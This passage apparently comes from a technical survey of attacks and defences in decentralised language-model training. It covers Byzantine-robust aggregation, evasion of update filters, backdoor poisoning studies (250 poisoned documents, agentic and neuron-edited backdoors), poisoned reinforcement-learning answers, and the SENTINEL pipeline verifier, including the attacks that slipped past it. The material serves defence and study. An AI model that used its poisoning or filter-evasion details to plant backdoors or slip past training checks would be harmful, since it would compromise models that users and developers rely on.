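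Rules that select a middle value can also discard honest information. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of honest updates that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their true mean is 0, but with an odd number of workers both Krum and the median return +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues also trained models on digits where each class was half as common as the one before. With no attackers, the models trained with Krum or the median learned only the two most common digits and stopped at about 75 percent accuracy. The trimmed mean did not have this problem. The team warns that language data can cause similar trouble, because updates from rare material look like outliers.

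### Room for a small, consistent bias

The attackers in the example sent numbers far from the rest. More careful attackers keep their updates within the spread of the honest ones. Some of that spread is due to chance, since each worker draws a different batch. The rest comes from differences in the workers' data. For example, one worker may have mostly French text and another mostly computer code.

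A simple calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the honest updates for one weight follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, which measures their typical distance from the mean. A Byzantine worker sends a value one *σ* below the mean. About 16 percent of honest updates are lower still, so a filter strict enough to remove this value would also remove many honest ones. If a fraction *ε* of the workers does the same, the average shifts by

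*ε* × *σ*

If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine and the true gradient is 1, the shift is 0.05 when *σ* is 0.5 and 0.2 when *σ* is 2. When *σ* is 10, the shift is 1 and cancels the gradient.

The shift is hard to notice in any one step. With ten workers, one of them Byzantine, it is 0.1*σ*, while chance moves the average by about 0.3*σ*. Over 1,000 steps, the shifts add up to 100*σ*, while the chance movements mostly cancel, leaving about 9*σ*. The honest gradients eventually counteract this drift, but only if it raises the loss.

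Not all honest updates follow a bell curve, and the worst case is larger. Suppose nine workers send 0 and one sends 1. If the odd one out is Byzantine, the honest average is 0. If it is honest and one of the zeros came from an attacker, the honest average is 1/9. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, state the general limit. For any rule, there are cases in which

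(distance from the honest average)² ≥ *f* / (*n* − 2*f*) × (variance of the honest updates)

For ten workers, this means an error of at least 0.35*σ* with one attacker, 0.58*σ* with two and 1.41*σ* with four. The rules used in practice have larger errors than this minimum. By the bounds of Bareilles and colleagues, the worst-case error with one attacker in ten is between 0.9*σ* and 2.6*σ* for Krum, and between 0.7*σ* and 1.6*σ* for a Multi-Krum that averages nine updates. All of these errors double when the spread doubles.

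Larger batches reduce the spread caused by chance, but not the spread caused by differences in the workers' data. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that these differences leave an error that no algorithm can remove, however long training lasts. The error is proportional to the fraction of Byzantine workers and to the variance between the honest workers' true gradients. Rejecting updates from the only worker with French text makes the model worse at French, but the server can't accept every unusual update without also accepting the attacker's.

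Published attacks have used this room to lower the accuracy of models that Krum, the median and similar filters were supposed to protect.

### Momentum, clipping and mixing

Karimireddy and colleagues trace part of the problem to memory. They prove that if a rule treats every step afresh, without tracking what each worker sent before, attackers can keep the model away from the best solution forever. Their remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

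*m*ₜ = (1 − *β*) *g*ₜ + *β* *m*ₜ₋₁

With *β* = 0.99, this averages over roughly the last 100 steps. The chance differences between honest workers largely cancel, so their standard deviation falls to about a tenth of *σ* or less. A Byzantine worker that keeps sending a value one *σ* below the mean is then at least ten standard deviations away, so a filter can easily find it.

Combined with a suitable filter, momentum guarantees that the harm from the attack fades as training continues, though training is slower. Ignoring constants, Karimireddy and colleagues' formula implies that 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, progress about as fast as nine honest workers. The guarantee also assumes that all honest workers draw from the same data and that the same workers remain Byzantine throughout. If attackers can switch identities between steps, a worker's history is no longer useful, and the researchers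 show that no algorithm can then reach the best solution. They suggest registering participants in advance, which requires someone to check identities. In an open run, attackers could get around the filter by rejoining under new names.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a filter called centered clipping. The server measures how far each new update is from the previous step's result, shortens any difference that exceeds a limit, and averages the resulting updates. With a previous result of 1 and a limit of 0.5, the honest updates in the seven-worker example pass unchanged, −5 and −35.1 each count as 0.5, and the new result is 0.87. Each attacker can move the result by at most 0.5/7, or about 0.07, whatever number it sends. The open Covenant-72B run also scaled updates by their length to limit any one peer's influence.

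Clipping does not compare pairs of workers, so it takes much less computation than Krum. Its proof covers runs in which at most a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, and the constant in the proven bound is 4,000, which is too large for the bound to be very informative about a real run. The experimental evidence is stronger. On an image-recognition task with 25 workers, of which 5 or 11 were Byzantine depending on the attack, clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Momentum generally improved the other filters too.

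Allouah and colleagues address the case where workers hold different data. Their method replaces each update with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a filter such as Krum or the median. In the example, each honest update becomes 1.02, the average of all five honest updates. The attackers' −5 and −35.1 become −0.26 and −7.5. The median of the seven updates is then 1.02, compared with 0.9 without the averaging.

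Mixing brings the honest updates closer together, so the filter has less spread to allow for. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing reduces the error to the smallest possible order when fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. The server must know an upper limit on the number of Byzantine workers, and it must again compare every pair of updates. In the basic version, each worker must also compute its gradient on all its data at every step. A more practical version uses random batches and momentum, but its guarantee holds only on average. Both versions still have the error caused by differences in the workers' data.

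All these methods limit the harm an attacker can do, but they don't prove who the attacker is. Banning a participant fairly requires other evidence, such as a recomputed step.

### A hidden signal in language models

Rules that check each weight separately allow larger total shifts as models grow. Suppose the noise in each of a million weights is independent and has standard deviation *σ*, and a Byzantine worker shifts every weight by *σ*. No single weight looks unusual, but the combined shift has a length of √1,000,000 × *σ* = 1,000*σ*, while the honest noise in that direction is only *σ*. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), this is why the error of the median and the trimmed mean can grow with the square root of the number of weights. The best possible rules avoid that growth, according to the same paper.

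Until recently, such rules were too slow for large models. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, present a faster one, RandEigen. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes updates far out in that direction, and repeats until the spread stops changing much. Its guarantee holds only if fewer than one in twelve workers are Byzantine, though the filter also worked in tests with one in five. It stopped all ten attacks tested, and without an attack it reduced accuracy by at most 2 percent. Lee and colleagues note that an attack might still succeed if it biased each step only slightly.

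Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, showed that a small, consistent signal can get past RandEigen in language models. The signal was a watermark rather than an attack. Data owners who worry that a company will misuse a model trained on their text can have a language model write training text with a secret statistical pattern in its choice of words. A model trained on that text picks up traces of the pattern, which the owner can test for later. In this study, the workers hiding a signal are the data owners, and the server uses the filter to try to remove their watermark.

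Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models with 30 workers, two of which used watermarked text. Each owner tested only for its own watermark, which was in about 3 percent of the data. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had never trained on the watermarked text. The team counted anything below 0.05 as a detection. These are the results for one of the two datasets, a collection of instructions and answers:

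| Model | Ordinary watermark, plain average | Ordinary watermark, RandEigen | CamoMark, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.000002 | 0.41 | 0.017 |
| Qwen, 600 million parameters | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.39 | 0.018 |
| LLaMA, 1 billion parameters | 0.00000001 | 0.82 | 0.0036 |

In the Pythia test, RandEigen removed about 98 percent of the contributions carrying the ordinary watermark, counted layer by layer. CamoMark, the team's own method, adjusts the watermarked updates so that they resemble updates from ordinary text but keep a weak trace of the pattern. Only about a fifth of these contributions got past the filter in the first round, but that was enough because the trace pointed the same way every time and built up over hundreds of rounds.

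The evidence for a watermark is modest when few workers use watermarks. On the second dataset, of web text, the p-values were between 0.019 and 0.046, and some signals disappeared after further training. When four of the 30 workers used watermarks and the owners pooled their tests, the p-value for Qwen fell to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Preparing the updates took up to 20 seconds per batch on the smallest model, but the workers did this only every five or ten rounds. The finished models' prediction error on ordinary text was at most 1.6 percent higher than without watermarks or filtering.

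The watermark is harmless, but RandEigen filters updates using only their numerical values, so a harmful signal of the same size and consistency might also get through. Huang and colleagues did not test one.

Another of their experiments supports the calculation about spread. The team gave the workers different mixtures of the two datasets and filtered their updates using mixing followed by Multi-Krum. The more the workers' data differed, the easier the watermark was to hide. For Pythia, the p-value fell from 0.010 with similar data to 0.00009 with very different data. RandEigen, in contrast, was too strict in this setting and removed every worker's update in some rounds.

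## Correct computation on poisoned data

Recomputing a training step can't reveal poisoned data, because the calculation is the same for an encyclopedia article as for a text written to implant a backdoor. The model still learns the backdoor even if the worker is honest and the record is complete.

The danger depends on how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Earlier studies gave the amount as a percentage of the training data, for example 0.1 percent. If an attacker needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens, more than an attacker could realistically plant.

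### 250 poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned data matters. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in total.

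The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team measured success by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ the probability of the *i*-th token. If every token has a probability of 1/200, the perplexity is 200. The models continued 300 test texts with and without the trigger, and the team compared the two perplexities. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

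The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of the results. With 250 poisoned documents, or about 420,000 tokens, the models ended training roughly as follows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
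| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, although its data contained the highest share of poison. With 500 poisoned documents, all four model sizes ended between about 355 and 460. No model learned the backdoor from 100 documents. In the successful runs, the gibberish appeared after a model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

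In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

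Fine-tuning gave a similar result. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch to German with over 80 percent success from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The team fitted a formula in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size *n*. When *n* rises from 1,000 to 100,000, ln(ln *n*) rises only from 1.9 to 2.4. The team cautions that other formulas might fit the data as well.

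### One member's share of the data

With these numbers, a small contributor to a collaboration can supply enough poison for the whole model. If 100 organisations each provide 1 percent of the 260 billion tokens, the 420,000 poisoned tokens make up 0.016 percent of one organisation's 2.6 billion. Capping each member's data doesn't help, because the cap would have to be below 250 documents, and several members could still split the poison between them.

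Spot checks are unlikely to find the poison either. If all documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the dataset has about 155 million of them. A reader who examines 10,000 at random has a 1.6 percent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. Examining 10,000 documents from only the member that supplied them raises the chance to 80 percent, but checking every member this way would require reading a million documents. Both percentages assume that the reader recognises a poisoned document on sight.

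Filters that compare workers' updates have few opportunities to catch the attack. If the guilty member's worker processes 100 documents per step, its share of the data lasts about 15,500 steps, and at most 250 of those steps include a poisoned document. In the rest, at least 98 percent, it computes its updates from clean documents only. Souly and colleagues trained without such a filter, so their results don't show whether one would catch the poisoned steps.

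Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This argument is much more reassuring for a company that selects its own data than for a collaboration whose members supply data directly, because every member already has the access that an outside attacker lacks.

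### Other behaviours, and training that comes later

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety rules, which earlier studies had found harder to implant. Souly and colleagues also did not show that their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. But that training directly targeted the implanted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it so precisely.

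*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, October 2026), a follow-up, tested a more dangerous behaviour. Zhang trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agents ran an attacker's command on the user's machine. With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the largest model did so about 92 percent of the time, and larger models were more vulnerable. The attack still worked occasionally at 0.0005 percent. If the largest model read 20 tokens per parameter, that would be 400,000 poisoned tokens, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But Zhang varied the percentage, so the experiment does not directly test whether the amount of poisoned text needed stays constant as models grow.

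*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. The poisoned text imitated public online discussions that favoured one of two named entities, and it contained no trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured entity 74 percent of the time, up from 55 percent. After clean instruction training, about 40 percent of the shift remained in the smallest model, but less than 15 percent remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. This may differ from Zhang's result because a general preference affects ordinary answers, which later training can correct, while a backdoor stays inactive unless the trigger appears.

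The amount of clean data can matter too. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer one particular person in German. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough, but 400 were not. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect stayed strong as the researchers added clean data, up to 400,000 examples. With 500, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Clean data was also necessary, since training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone produced the behaviour at most 4 percent of the time. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison also depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one behaviour under one training procedure, and a developer can't treat a smaller number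 as safe.

### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Filters that compare numerical updates don't apply when workers exchange written answers instead, as they can in GRPO. Blagoev and colleagues tested what one dishonest participant can do in this setting. In their main experiments, four participants each trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics or coding problems, and one of them shared poisoned answers that could still earn full marks.

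| What the attacker added to correct answers | Effect on the honest participants' models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Almost every answer contained the phrase |
| A false sum | About 90% of the relevant calculations repeated the error |
| Calls to an unnecessary code library | More than half of the programs used the library |
| Needless length | Answers became more than twice as long |

The library may be the most serious case, because its owner could add harmful code after people start using the model. The false sum barely affected answers to other mathematics problems, so an overall test score would hardly have changed. The damage also spreads without further help from the attacker. Blagoev and colleagues explain in a summary of their work that the honest models begin to write the unwanted phrase themselves and pass it on in the answers they share.

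The team proposed two defences. If all participants hold the same model, each can run an incoming answer through its own copy and check whether the model could plausibly have chosen each token. If their models differ, a separate language model can act as a judge, reading each answer and looking for errors or irrelevant content. An answer's score then becomes

*r* = *r*(rule) × *r*(judge)

where *r*(judge) is 0 for a rejected answer and 1 for an accepted one. In the first version of the paper, the two defences caught these shares of the poisoned answers:

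| Defence | Irrelevant phrase | False sum |
|---|---|---|
| Checking token probabilities | 100% | 21.5% |
| Language model as judge | 91.7% | 95.2% |

The probability check mostly missed the false sum because a small model sometimes makes the same mistake on its own. After "2 + 2 =", the token "5" is wrong but plausible enough to pass. The judge did much better on this attack because it checks the content, but it also slowed learning, and an attacker might find wording that gets past it. Participants must also agree on a judge that is already good at the task.

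Blagoev and colleagues first said that they had not managed to use the judge on code. In a later version of the paper, they report that the defences stop every attack except one that makes answers longer, because a long correct answer is hard to distinguish from a malicious one. Limiting the length of answers can reduce the damage, but the limit has to suit the task.

The team also tried using the model being trained as its own judge, which would make a second model unnecessary, but the model ended up accepting everything. Training rewarded it for high-scoring answers, including those from other participants, and never for rejecting a poisoned one.

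### Checking that the agreed model produced the text

Prime Intellect faced a similar problem with INTELLECT-2 (2025), a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Outside contributors ran the model to write answers, and the project then trained it on those answers. A contributor could save money by using a smaller model, or send text from another source. Prime Intellect used TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues published in 2025, to detect such substitutions.

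TOPLOC takes a fingerprint of the model's internal activations as the model generates text. The contributor's machine selects the largest activations in the last layer, compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and sends them with the text. A validator runs the finished text through the agreed model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating the text again, because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. TOPLOC accepts the small rounding differences between types of GPU, which a comparison of ordinary hashes would not. In its developers' tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

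Matching activations prove that the agreed model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A contributor can write an answer by hand, run it through the correct model and obtain a valid fingerprint. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checked whether the tokens had plausible probabilities under the model. This check is similar to Blagoev and colleagues' probability check, so a false statement to which the model assigns a high probability could pass it too.

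A contributor can also cheat by selecting among genuine answers. In Blagoev and colleagues' lengthening attack, the attacker asked the model the same question many times and shared the longest correct answer. The agreed model did write that answer, so its activations and token probabilities would look normal. One remedy is to fix the random numbers the model uses to choose words. If everyone knows these numbers and the computation is exactly reproducible, each question has only one valid answer, which another participant can regenerate and compare. This prevents contributors from altering or selecting answers, but it requires identical models and strictly deterministic software.

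Even a perfect check of this kind cannot show whether the agreed model was clean, the questions were suitable, or the scoring rule rewards the right things. If the model already has a backdoor, an honest contributor will reproduce its output.

### Fixing, assigning and screening the data

The first safeguard for the data is to freeze the dataset before training. A coordinator can divide it into numbered pieces, called shards, hash each one and publish the Merkle root of all the hashes. Any worker that downloads a shard can then confirm that it has the agreed version. This is especially useful when a dataset is a list of web addresses, because a page can change after a curator inspects it and before a worker downloads it. Even a harmless edit changes the hash, so a project that wants to keep all its data has to store its own copy.

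The coordinator can also assign shards to workers, ideally by an unpredictable random draw. A worker then can't choose its own data without breaking a rule, and auditors can replay training steps to check whether it used the shard it declared. In reinforcement learning, assigning the questions would hinder the false-sum attack, which required the attacker to pick questions containing the right calculation. It would not stop the code-library attack, which worked when all participants answered the same questions. Assignment is also impossible in collaborations whose members join because their data must stay private, as hospitals might.

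Hashing and random assignment keep the dataset unchanged, including any poison already in it. If shard 412 contains a poisoned document, the shard still passes the hash check, and random assignment only determines which honest worker trains on it.

Provenance records help to trace a poisoned document by showing where each piece of data came from, who collected it and who changed it, with a digital signature for each entry. If a developer later discovers a backdoor, they can use the records to identify other data from the same source and restart training from a checkpoint that predates all of it. But a valid signature doesn't mean that the content is safe. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes an attack on software packages in June 2026 in which the attackers took over a publisher's release credentials. They published 32 poisoned packages, in more than 90 versions, with signatures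 attesting to the packages' origin. Someone who stole a data supplier's credentials could sign poisoned documents in the same way.

Detecting poisoned data therefore requires examining the content. Screening software can flag text with unusually high perplexity, which should catch gibberish, but Souly and colleagues note that this raises false alarms because real data is full of odd text. If a filter wrongly flags one document in 1,000, it removes about 155,000 harmless documents from the set of 155 million. Losing a thousandth of the data matters little unless the flagged documents are mostly in a rare language or an unusual format that the model needs to learn.

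Screening can be useful even if it misses some poison. If a filter removes 90 percent of 250 poisoned documents, 25 remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to implant the gibberish backdoor. An attacker who wants 250 to get through has to submit 2,500, which makes discovery more likely. But the filter has to recognise the poison, and a perplexity filter would miss fluent text with a harmful message because its perplexity is normal. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a response to a secret prompt although neither appears in the training data, so a filter that searches for the harmful response would find nothing.

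Defenders have an advantage in timing. Anthropic notes that attackers must choose their poisoned examples first, while defenders can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. A project that keeps the exact dataset can screen it again when better tools become available.

### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints from outside

Many projects begin with someone else's dataset or model. INTELLECT-2, for instance, started from an existing open model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report by Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents act against their users, including by running an attacker's code. A poisoned starting checkpoint affects a collaboration much as poisoned data does, except that the backdoor is in the model from the beginning.

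An attacker may not need any training data to prepare such a checkpoint. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable agent a backdoor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. Screening the original training data would therefore miss it. A hash reveals the edit if the original developer published the hash of the clean weights, and replay reveals it if someone changes the weights in the middle of a recorded run. Neither method works when the edited model is the only version anyone has seen. Microsoft found that AI agents based on the most capable models can detect the unusual weights.

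Other tools search a finished model for signs of a backdoor. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gets the model to reveal fragments of its training data, looks for recurring patterns, and uses them to reconstruct possible triggers. This requires running the model but not retraining it. AI News reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20 percent. Backdoors whose output varies, such as one that inserts different security flaws into different programs, have no single response for a scanner to look for.

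## SENTINEL: coordinator-run checks between the layers of a model

Krum, the median and similar filters compare several workers' versions of the same update, so they don't work directly on the activations and gradients that pass between pipeline stages. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out that if each stage has only one worker, there is nothing to compare. Extra copies of a stage help only partly, because each copy processes different text and activations vary with the text even more than gradients do. For the same reason, the next stage can't replace a suspicious activation with the median of the other copies' activations.

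A small example shows how the damage travels. Take a model with three stages, each of which multiplies the number it receives by a single weight. The weights are 2, 0.5 and 3, so an input of 1 becomes 2, then 1, then 3. The right answer is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. Now the worker in stage two sends −1 instead of 1 and does everything else correctly:

| | Honest | Stage two flips the sign |
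|---|---|---|
| Output of the model | 3 | −3 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Gradient for the weight in stage three | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient that stage three sends back | 3 | −15 |
| Gradient that stage two sends back | 1.5 | −7.5 |
| Gradient for the weight in stage one | 1.5 | −7.5 |

The worker in stage one made no mistake, but its weight moves in the wrong direction, and five times as far as it should have moved in the right direction. If the worker in stage two had falsified only the gradient it sends back, this would have affected only stage one, not stage three.

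Lu and colleagues tried both kinds of attack while fine-tuning language models split over six machines. One stage either flipped the signs of its activations or replaced its gradients with noise. At an attack rate of 70 percent, the perplexity of a 350-million-parameter model on web text rose from 41 to about 3,580 under either attack. At 30 percent, sign flipping left the same model slightly better than the clean one, perhaps because the clean model had overfitted, but it raised the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 53 to 989.

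### Computing every stage twice

Lu and colleagues propose repeating every stage's work as a defence. Each worker also holds a copy of the previous stage's layers, recomputes that stage's output and compares the result with what it received. It gets the input for this check directly from the worker two stages back, so a cheater can't supply a false input to match a false output. In the example, stage three receives 2 from stage one, multiplies it by 0.5 to get 1, and raises an alarm because stage two sent −1.

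The alarm doesn't show which stage cheated, since stage three could be falsely accusing stage two. Lu and colleagues therefore add a trusted central server that relays all the traffic, which makes it possible to trace the fault to two neighbouring stages. The server skips both for that training step and continues with the rest of the model.

Lu and colleagues argue that this detects every attack, but they assume that only one stage is malicious. If two neighbouring stages cooperate, the second can choose not to report the first. The method also adds a lot of computation, though Lu and colleagues did not measure how much. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that duplicating all the work would halve the speed of a run, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second, because half the workers would only repeat what the other half did.

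Checking only a sample of the work takes less computation. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline system in which validators pick a worker at random and rerun part of its training, without the worker knowing when this happens. Quinque and colleagues also propose sending each batch through a random path of workers and recording the loss, so that a worker whose batches keep ending in high losses stands out. They tested this idea only in a toy simulation, which assumed that a bad worker raises the loss by 10 percent. Dolatabadi and colleagues object to random checks because some attacks wreck training within a few steps, possibly before a check reaches the attacker.

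### Running averages and thresholds

SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues developed at Pluralis Research, checks all the traffic without recomputing any of it. The coordinator places trusted machines, called verifier nodes, between consecutive stages, and everything the workers send passes through them. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations:

*m*ₜ = *β* *m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*) *a*ₜ

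where *a*ₜ is the average over the stage's workers at step *t*. It keeps a second running average for the gradients. The main experiments used *β* = 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, so the averages cover roughly the last ten and the last five steps.

The running average is not the correct output for any particular batch, and honest workers are always some distance from it. The verifier learns how large that distance usually is. It measures it in four ways:

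- the mean absolute difference between the worker's numbers and the average
- the squared difference after rescaling both to the same mean and spread
- the share of numbers whose sign differs from the average's
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how the two sets of numbers are distributed along random directions.

For each measure, the verifier sorts the distances it accepted over the past 100 steps and finds the quartiles *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of them lie. It flags a worker whose distance *Γ* satisfies

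|*Γ* − *q*₂| ≥ *k* (*q*₃ − *q*₁)

on any of the four measures. Suppose the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and *k* is 1.5. The verifier then flags any distance that is at most 0.7 or at least 1.3. The lower limit is useful against a lazy worker that skips the computation and returns something close to the running average, since its distance would be near zero. The software adjusts *k* during training to keep false alarms near a target, typically below 1 percent.

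The verifier bans a worker after five violations, and takes one violation off the worker's count after 100 clean steps in a row. It bans a worker immediately for a deviation about 100 times the threshold. When it flags an activation, it notifies the verifiers further along so that they don't flag honest workers for processing a corrupted batch. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with their running average, which looks normal to the workers.

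Sometimes the data or the model changes so much that honest workers look abnormal. If the verifier flags more than half of a stage's workers at once, it treats this as such a change, drops the flags and lets the average adapt. Attackers who make up more than half of a stage's workers and act together would therefore pass as normal.

The averages must start from uncorrupted data, so only honest workers took part in the first 1,000 steps of the main experiments. Including earlier steps in the averages also proved essential. In a test with outdated activations, when Dolatabadi and colleagues compared workers only with the current step's average, 77 percent of the accused workers were honest and the loss ended at 6.25 instead of about 3.8.

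### The convergence guarantee

Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a proof that attackers who stay under the threshold can do only limited harm. Suppose a fraction *γ* of a stage's workers each change their activations by at most *ε*. The proof assumes that a distance never changes by more than *L* times the change in its inputs. The attack then moves an attacker's distance by at most *Lε* through its own false numbers, plus *Lγε* because the attackers also shift the running average. With a fixed threshold *τ*, they remain undetected if

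*ε* ≤ *τ* / (*L*(1 + *γ*))

At the largest such *ε*, the gradient for the stage's weights changes by at most *ζ* = *γGε*, where *G* measures how strongly the layers can amplify the error. For gradient descent with momentum over *T* steps, the proof concludes that

average of ‖gradient‖² ≤ (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / (*αT*) + (*Cζ*² + *Dσ*²) / *α*

where *σ*² is the ordinary noise in the gradients and *α*, *C* and *D* depend on the training settings. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second remains. Training therefore reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat, and a stricter threshold makes it flatter.

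*ζ* is not a real limit on what an undetected attacker can do. The argument shows that small tampering goes undetected, but not that the verifier catches anything larger. For example, if the running average of some number is 0 and an honest worker would send 2, an attacker can send −2 without changing the absolute difference from the average.

The assumptions also don't match practice well. The share of differing signs breaks the rule about *L*, because an arbitrarily small change to a number near zero can flip its sign. The experiments used the AdamW optimizer, which the proof doesn't cover. *G* can also be very large. If each of 15 later stages could multiply an error by 1.5, their combined factor would be about 440.

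The proof also requires an honest majority at every stage, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority overall. Suppose a run has 16 stages with eight workers each, and every worker has a 25 percent chance of being malicious. There is then about an 86 percent chance that at least one stage has four or more malicious workers, and so lacks an honest majority. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers a run can tolerate when workers are assigned to stages at random, but for a run of this size the result is negative, so it provides no guarantee. With 100 workers per stage, the formula allows about 530 attackers among 1,600 workers at 95 percent confidence.

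### Which attacks it caught

The main experiments trained a 600-million-parameter model with this layout of 128 workers, simulated on a few GPU servers. Dolatabadi and colleagues avoided the problem of unlucky assignment by making exactly two of the eight workers malicious at each exposed stage. The first stage and the last two were always honest, and only a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. These are some of the results after 5,000 steps on one dataset, where the loss without any attack was 3.82:

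| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Accused workers who were guilty | Final loss without checks | Final loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of zero | 100% | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Outdated activations | 100% | 89% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Activations with added noise | 92% | 85% | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Outdated gradients | 100% | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients made of normal-looking noise | 79% | 100% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
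| Gradients with some signs flipped | 0% | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL stopped every attack that would have ruined the model, usually by banning the attacker within about seven steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the attacks it misses have a negligible effect, but the last row doesn't support this, since a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means a perplexity of 54 instead of 46. One likely reason SENTINEL missed this attack is that gradients from different batches largely cancel, which leaves their running average close to zero. Flipping a gradient's sign then barely changes its distance from that average.

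In a harder test, three of the eight workers at each exposed stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. SENTINEL caught 87 to 92 percent of the malicious workers on three datasets, and 8 to 18 percent of the workers it accused were honest. The final loss stayed within about 0.01 of that of a clean run. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, it caught 69 percent of the attackers, and the loss was 0.05 higher than in a clean run.

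False accusations were more common in some settings. When attackers flipped the signs of some activations on a second dataset, nearly half of the accused workers were honest. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model and outdated activations, more than 60 percent of those accused were honest. False accusations also rose sharply when more than 60 percent of the attackers acted together.

In another test, the attackers knew the method, kept their own running averages and drifted slowly away from them. SENTINEL caught every such worker. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one strategy, and the sign-flipping attackers evaded detection without knowing anything about the verifier.

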